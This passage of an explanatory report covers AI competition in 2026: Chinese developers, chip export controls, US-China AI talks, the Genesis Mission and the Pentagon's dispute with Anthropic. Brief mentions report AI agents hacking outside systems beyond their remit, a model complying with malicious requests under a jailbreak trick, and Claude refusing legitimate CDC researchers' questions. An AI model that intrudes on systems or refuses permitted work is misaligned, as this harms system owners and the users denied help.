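On the other hand, Anthropic's managers now have to defend its share price every day. The listing made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so a fall in the price hurts the researchers the company most needs to keep. The price can also move quickly. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell below $83 the following week.

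On 30 November, the day Amodei described the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. The rise is weak evidence of what investors think of caution, because Anthropic joined a major share index that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Six weeks is also a short delay for a company that can keep selling its current products. A delay long enough for OpenAI to take many of Anthropic's customers would test investors much more, and the company's new shareholders have not yet faced one.

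## China: competing companies under state direction

At least half a dozen Chinese companies build advanced AI models, and they compete for users, researchers and scarce chips much as American companies do. American officials and AI executives nevertheless often talk about "China" as if it were one developer that the United States has to outrun. The Chinese state steers its AI companies more closely than Washington steers American ones, but it doesn't choose their models or pay for most of the work, so Chinese AI is a state-guided industry rather than a government-led programme. The government leads much more directly in semiconductors, so China offers a rare chance to compare two degrees of state leadership in the same country.

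### Rival developers and a price war

| Company | Background | Models | How it releases them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou | DeepSeek | Publishes the weights |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud group | Qwen | Publishes many, but sells some of the largest only as a service |
| Moonshot | Beijing start-up, with Alibaba among its investors | Kimi | Publishes the weights |
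| Zhipu (or Z.ai) | Came out of Tsinghua University | GLM | Publishes the weights |
| ByteDance | Owner of the video app Douyin | Doubao | Keeps most of them closed |

Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Xiaomi also build models. The lead changes hands in China too. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged a Moonshot model to be China's best and reported that a growing number of companies were at the domestic frontier. By April 2026, it ranked a DeepSeek model first among Chinese models.

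These companies compete hard on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a model for 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens, which are short pieces of text. Within about two weeks ByteDance and Alibaba had undercut DeepSeek or cut their own prices, in Alibaba's case by up to 97%, and Baidu had made two models free. Prices are still low. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

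Chinese companies also compete by giving away open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. This helps little-known companies find users abroad who would not send their data to China. But companies find it hard to charge for a model that customers can download, they cannot recall the weights after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards. Some Chinese companies now seem to be withholding the weights of their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

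### How the state steers them

The Chinese government's 2017 and 2025 AI plans set national goals without specifying what companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba should build next. The 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more specific, but its main targets are for adoption. It calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

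Public money matters less for models than people often assume. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A month later, Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. Even that three-year total is less than a tenth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

Much of the public support comes from cities, which compete to attract companies. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. Other cities hand out computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shenzhen offered up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in July 2025. A voucher lowers the cost of training a model, but the company still decides which model to train. The state is also a customer.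 Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and the Chinese military has bought them to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

The state has more control over release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services. Under the accompanying technical standard, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Every competitor has to meet this minimum, as vaccine makers have to meet the FDA's, but much of it concerns political content. It also doesn't apply to models used only inside a company, so it would not slow a company that used a powerful model for AI research.

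The remaining pressure is mostly informal and harder to confirm. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the training kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance requiring state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. All three reports relied on unnamed sources. In January 2026, however, the commerce ministry publicly announced that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

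The Chinese government could stop an AI developer. In 2020 its regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, by the payments company Ant, two days before trading was due to start. The government has not publicly stopped a training run at any of the leading AI companies. It could also combine the companies' efforts, perhaps in response to an American national project, but so far it has let them compete.

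### Chips, where the state leads

The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second followed in 2019 with 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion. The three funds total about $95 billion and mostly buy shares in chip companies. The government also set a target of making about 70% of the chips China needs by 2025.

The results are uneven. According to the research company IC Insights, factories in China supplied 16.7% of the country's chips in 2021, and Chinese-owned companies made less than half of those. In Wuhan, a company that had promised a 128-billion-yuan factory collapsed without producing a commercial chip. In 2022 the authorities put several of the fund's senior managers under investigation for corruption. But in 2023 engineers who took apart a new Huawei phone found a processor more advanced than many people outside China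 had thought its maker, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could produce.

SMIC made that processor without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced equipment for printing circuits on silicon. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older deep-ultraviolet machines, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship one to China. With older machines, a factory has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

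In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The sources said the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and its existence has not been confirmed. According to the report, Huawei was coordinating a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers, and people involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but the sources thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its own prototype to commercial production.

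Huawei's role is unusual because it is a private company that also sells the chips. Unlike the design bureaus of the Soviet Moon programme, it has a commercial motive to succeed. It also has reason to favour suppliers that suit its own products, and other Chinese chip designers have to compete with a company that helps organise their industry.

### Why chips lag further than models

China's model developers, which mostly compete with private money, are months behind the United States, while its state-led chip industry is years behind. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, puts the chip gap at "probably many years", though he has a policy to defend. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

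Three other differences could explain most of the gap between models and chips, so the gap doesn't by itself show that state leadership is worse. Model developers can read each other's papers, download each other's weights and hire each other's staff, whereas a chip factory needs machines that only a few foreign companies know how to make. Export controls target those machines. And the state probably took charge of chips because private investors wouldn't fund such a long and doubtful attempt to catch up, in which case the difficulty led to state leadership rather than resulting from it.

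The years before October 2022, when the United States imposed its broadest export controls, help a little in separating these explanations. Most Chinese chipmakers could still buy most foreign equipment then, except EUV machines, but the industry was nowhere near its target. So export controls can't be the whole explanation. But no private Chinese effort of similar size tried the same thing, so nobody can say whether one would have done better.

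### Measuring the gap in models

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and Epoch AI estimates that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI found a similar gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from educational testing that estimates model ability and question difficulty together, and it weighted five subject areas equally. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are more informative. CAISI also chose its tests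 before seeing the results. Because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, its estimate is worth comparing with others, but this connection is not a strong reason to dismiss it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model performed significantly below the latest frontier models. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. That figure compares models by how they are released, not by country, though people sometimes quote it as the Chinese gap.

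Estimates of the gap differ partly because of how it is calculated. Capabilities rise in jumps as companies release models, so a new Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the nearest weaker American model makes the gap look too long, and counting from the nearest stronger one makes it look too short. Fitting a smooth line through each country's models, as CAISI did, avoids having to choose between the two. None of these methods covers unreleased models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months in 2026, so the true gap was probably wider than the public one for at least part of the year.

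A reasonable summary for 2026 is that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind the American leader. Only a few weeks typically separate one American leader from the next, so an American company that slows down would normally lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one.

### Chips that companies buy, rent or smuggle

Export controls make it very hard to tell whether China's way of organising AI is better or worse than America's. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. If Chinese developers are seven months behind with far fewer chips, they might be level or ahead if they had as many as American developers, or they might waste the extra chips and remain behind.

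A few of Epoch AI's estimates allow a crude comparison. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same month the American company xAI released Grok 4, trained with perhaps a hundred times as much, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Qwen3 scored 145 on the index and Grok 4 scored 147. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August, used about as much training compute as Qwen3 and scored 140, although the margins of error overlap. On these figures, Alibaba used its training compute more efficiently than the American companies. But gpt-oss-120b wasn't OpenAI's best model, and Alibaba may have had help that the compute estimates don't include.

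One possible kind of help is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can save a lot of computing power because the other company has already made the discoveries. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Some of China's speed may therefore depend on American speed, and if American companies slowed down together, Chinese companies that rely on distillation would slow down too. Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown would then reduce the American lead less than critics fear. How much Chinese companies depend on distillation is disputed, and no outsider has measured it.

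Chinese companies can also get around the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips abroad was easier, because the law covered their sale but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally import.

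On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington has relaxed other controls and lets Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip, under licence. But Bessent reports "a paucity of orders" because China wants to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both governments therefore contribute to Chinese developers' shortage of chips.

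### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is probably the fullest statement by an AI company of why the United States should widen its lead. It argues that computing power matters more than anything else, that China can't make enough, and that Chinese developers keep up only through distillation and by getting round export controls. If the United States closed both routes, it says, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Companies would then feel less pressure to skip safety tests, and China would have more reason to negotiate. Anthropic also fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best models, including automated surveillance and repression.

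Anthropic would gain commercially from this, because its Chinese competitors charge less and, by its account, copy its models. The 12-to-24-month figure comes from a scenario, not a calculation that others can check.

The safety argument has some support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be more cautious if its lead is larger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has made him more willing to talk to China about AI. But even if every Chinese developer were two years behind, OpenAI and Google would still be close behind Anthropic, whose policy makes a pause depend on its lead over any competitor. A wide national lead would help mainly if the American government used it to slow all its companies down.

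Anthropic also points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. However, NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to such tricks than other Chinese open-weight models.

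The strongest objection to the export controls is that they may push China to build what it would otherwise have bought. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025 because they had encouraged Chinese rivals. He wanted to sell chips, so he was no more neutral than Anthropic. Anthropic correctly replies that China's chip funds predate the controls, but the order to use domestic chips and the reported EUV programme both became more urgent afterwards. The controls may slow Chinese AI for several years and weaken American influence over it later.

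In China, people who need chips seem to take American chip controls more seriously than people who sell the Chinese alternative. Justin Lin, then technical head of Qwen, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in 2025 that there was no need to worry, because linking many weaker chips could make up for the lack of better ones.

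### Two governments pointing at each other

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026, *Bessent*). (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI in general.) Chinese leaders use American restrictions to argue for self-reliance. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for China to master advanced chips and basic software on its own.

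Each side's defensive measures give the other a reason to speed up. The United States restricts chip exports to China, so China spends more on making its own, and American officials then cite that spending as a reason for further restrictions. Officials on both sides may sincerely believe in the danger, but citing a rival also helps anyone who wants funding or fewer rules, as citing Japan helped Robert Cooper at DARPA.

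The United States can test Chinese models within days of their release, so it is unlikely to misjudge China's current capabilities as badly as it misjudged the Soviet Union's during the missile gap, when it had little idea what the Soviets possessed. China's intentions are harder to judge. The AI Plus targets suggest that the government mainly wants AI used across the economy, while DeepSeek's founder openly aims for AGI. If American officials assume that the government shares DeepSeek's goal, they may again be racing toward something that their rival's government values less than they do.

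### Where the talks stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments held a first AI dialogue just before Xi visited Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that one calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the other an "AI" dialogue.

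The planned US-China AI incident channel is meant for cases like the OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in July. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

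Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain under human control but set no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

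The incident channel hasn't advanced much either. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides have agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but it remains unclear what it would cover or how it would work. This is a weaker commitment than the September promise to establish one. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI during the trip, although he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

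Nothing the governments have announced would limit how fast either country develops AI. In the RAND models, two cautious countries can stay cautious only if each can detect cheating, but inspections of data centres or training runs are not on the agenda. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

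The new chip rule has added to the friction, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). They will have to divide their attention between the AI talks, tariffs, rare earths and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

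## What the US government has done since 2025

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an AI programme that the government compares to the Manhattan Project. He gave it to the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that grew out of that wartime project. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, but it does not build frontier models. Over the following year, other parts of the government dealt much more with the companies that build them.

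### What the Genesis Mission builds

The main product of the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a shared platform. According to the programme's website, it will connect supercomputers, scientific instruments, AI systems and data from the department's 17 national laboratories. A materials scientist might use an AI model to suggest an alloy, simulate the alloy on a supercomputer, have an automated laboratory make it, and then train the model on the results.

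The department also set 26 challenges, such as speeding up fusion energy, predicting water supplies and cleaning up nuclear sites. There are now 33, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the original 26 came largely from work the laboratories were already doing.

AI companies take part in the Genesis Mission as suppliers and partners. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the first to sign. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, and the companies remain separate competitors. By November 2026 about 70 organisations had joined the programme's consortium, and industry had promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models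 and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The help may cost the companies less than that if they valued it at the prices they charge customers.

The department received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 297 projects across all 50 states. It had offered $294 million for this work, so an even split would give each project just under $1 million. It awarded another $320 million to build the platform. Research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

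Most of the first year's results are tools and preparations. The department has unveiled the platform, and the laboratories have prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. Ten laboratories also contributed to a free set of tools that helps researchers use AI coding assistants, described in Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*. A year is too short to expect much more, especially since the department announced the first projects only in July.

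Genesis is small compared with both the AI industry and the Manhattan Project, which it invokes. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. Four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, or $5 billion every two and a half days. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, roughly equivalent to $125 billion today.

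Much of the money for Genesis isn't new, either. IFP found that most of the early funding came from the Energy Department's ordinary budget, including money for work it was already funding. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

### One goal or 26

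IFP supports the programme but objects that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". It wants the department to choose a handful of priorities with measurable results. One challenge already has measurable targets, which are to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. IFP also thinks the department should decide whether its first priority is to meet the challenges or to build a platform for scientists in general, because the two need different laboratories and staff.

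This seems like good advice for getting useful results. A goal like "double the productivity of research" would be as hard to confirm as the tenfold speed-up in Laye's proposed Warp Speed for AI. But choosing fewer priorities would be difficult, because some laboratories would lose and members of Congress from their states might then oppose the funding. At an event in November, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to name a single project by which to judge Genesis.

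Genesis is also unlikely to start a race, because it has no single goal that China could reach first. Its ten-year productivity target gives nobody much reason to skip a safety test to save time. In return for their help, AI companies in the consortium get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. That access may help them improve their models for science, but there is no sign that it has changed how fast they develop new models.

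### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's strongest pressure on an AI company was over how the military could use its model. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

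According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat contradicted the first, which treated Claude as too dangerous to use.

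Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by early March the Pentagon had formally designated it as one under two laws. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work.

Losing the contract itself did Anthropic little financial harm. The contract was worth $200 million over two years, or about $50 million in the first half of 2026, which was 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

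There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's demand, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers for military decisions. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon could have accepted that offer, so the stronger objection is to the penalties it added.

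### Two laws and two judgments

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first law didn't cover Anthropic. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. She permanently blocked the designation made under that law, along with related measures.

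In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The underlying law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show bad intent. It accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military could do with it, even if Anthropic made no further changes to the model. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

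The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the incident supports part of the Pentagon's concern, because a model could refuse an order during an operation, whereas a contract clause could not stop the Pentagon from using Claude.

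The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The majority in Washington found no causal link between the company's public statements and the designation, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the government could now treat other contractors it dislikes the same way. For example, a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over an unpaid bill might count as a risk.

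Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts seldom grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant this one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

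The government has kept some ties with Anthropic. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model.

The dispute affected the incentive to be careful, though it didn't directly concern how fast anyone trained a new model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. On the night of 27 February, a few hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force, so a less cautious company did not simply replace a more cautious one. But when a large buyer can choose among rivals, a company that insists on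 any restriction risks losing revenue. If the government had only one supplier, as it would if a merger left a single American developer, it would have to negotiate.

The punishment did not cripple Anthropic, as its stock market listing in November showed. A smaller company with mostly military customers might have given in.

### What the Defense Production Act could do

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The act clearly lets the government put its own orders first, but it may not let the government buy a product on terms the seller refuses to offer anyone. Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions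 were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to obey every lawful military order was a product it did not make. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the model Anthropic had already supplied, and that if such restrictions counted as regular terms, a supplier could escape the act by writing them into its contracts.

The act's effect on the race would depend on what the government ordered. If it demanded a large share of one company's computing power, that company would have less left for training and would fall behind its American rivals. If it instead gave data centres priority for scarce electrical equipment, as it gave vaccine makers priority for supplies, the whole industry could move faster.

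The act might also give companies that want to slow down some of the antitrust protection they seek, if the president were willing to use it. One section lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this section during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to delay training would be very different, and officials would have to explain why producing less AI for a time served national defence.

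### Shares in Intel, and perhaps in OpenAI

In August 2025, the government bought just under 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but mostly not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The original grants required Intel to reach construction and production milestones before it received most of the money. The new deal removed those milestones and gave Intel $5.7 billion in cash sooner. The government gained a share of any future profit but lost one of its few direct ways to make Intel move faster. By contrast, in its cargo programme, NASA took no stake in the company and paid it only for reaching milestones.

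A shareholder with no influence over management does little to change how fast a company works. A "golden share", by contrast, gives its owner a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. In June 2025, the government obtained one in U.S. Steel that lets the president block the closure of some plants. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block a model release or stop the company from moving model weights abroad.

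The proposed government stake in OpenAI would matter for a different reason because OpenAI, unlike the chipmaker Intel, decides when to train and release frontier models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government owned 5% of an AI company worth $1 trillion. If it ordered a safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth, its stake would lose $5 billion. That is small relative to the federal budget, but a treasury secretary who had promised taxpayers a profit might still object.

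The government would also have a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic or Google, for example when awarding contracts. Owning an equal share of every leading developer would mostly remove that problem. The companies would still want to beat each other, as they do now despite sharing some shareholders.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to work to stop their systems from unintentionally hacking other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

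The accord slightly reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because a company that pays for an audit knows that its main American rivals have promised to do the same. But it is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. An auditor can also check that a model does what its designers intended without checking whether what they intended is safe. A company could still release a model that failed its audit, unlike a vaccine that the FDA refused to authorise.

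A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements. A company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place would run a real legal risk. This gives companies a reason to report their test results truthfully, but little reason to run harder tests.

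Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. The deadline would be about 1 February 2027 if the count began on the day Trump announced the force.

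The Force will examine how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It is not a laboratory and has no power to stop a training run. Better reporting would be useful, especially because the proposed incident channel with China depends on the US government knowing what US companies' systems have done.

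The Force's main purpose, though, is to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. An official with that view is likely to ask for strong evidence before recommending a delay. Clayton's concern is the race with China, while most of the pressure on companies to hurry comes from each other. The Force could still recommend rules that apply equally to every American company, since such rules would not favor one over another.

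### Soft nationalization as a forecast

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in *Soft Nationalization* that the United States was unlikely to put its AI companies into a single government project. They expected officials to gain control gradually by combining partial measures as national security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

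The first half of the forecast has done well. By the end of November 2026 the government had used contracts, blacklisting, a shareholding, export controls and a voluntary accord, and had threatened to use the Defense Production Act. It had not taken over an AI company. The four powers that The Cairo Review proposed to ask about show how far this went:

| Power | Who held it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
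| Custody of the weights | The companies, although Anthropic could not reach Claude once it was running in a national security system |
| Releasing a model or holding it back | The companies |
| Deciding who gets access | Mostly the companies; the government could exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and restrict chip exports |
| The last word in a disagreement | Still before the courts for military contracts; otherwise mostly the companies |

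The second half of the forecast, that government control would grow steadily, has held up less well. In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to share safety-test results, so the government gave up one power before it began to collect others. The Pentagon's strongest measure pushed Anthropic away from the state, whereas the forecast implied closer control. Officials used their powers mainly to remove a company's limits on military use, and hardly at all to influence how it trained its models.

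The forecast is also hard to disprove, because almost any new measure would count as a step towards soft nationalization. A better test would be whether the government can block a model's release over its developer's objections. American officials had no general power to do so in late 2026. The companies themselves chose to delay or shelve several models that year.

### Why seizing a company would be difficult

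In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he didn't think this was likely on the current course. He was not offering to hand OpenAI over to the government.

A president who wanted to take over an AI company would first need a law from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 against him because Congress had not given him the power. If Congress passed such a law for AI, the Constitution would still require the government to pay fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it listed, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

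If the government took over an AI company, it might gain little, because the researchers could resign and the government cannot force them to work. A steel mill, by contrast, keeps its value when the owner changes, and most of its workers will probably stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their rival Anthropic against the Pentagon, which suggests that at least some researchers would resist a takeover.

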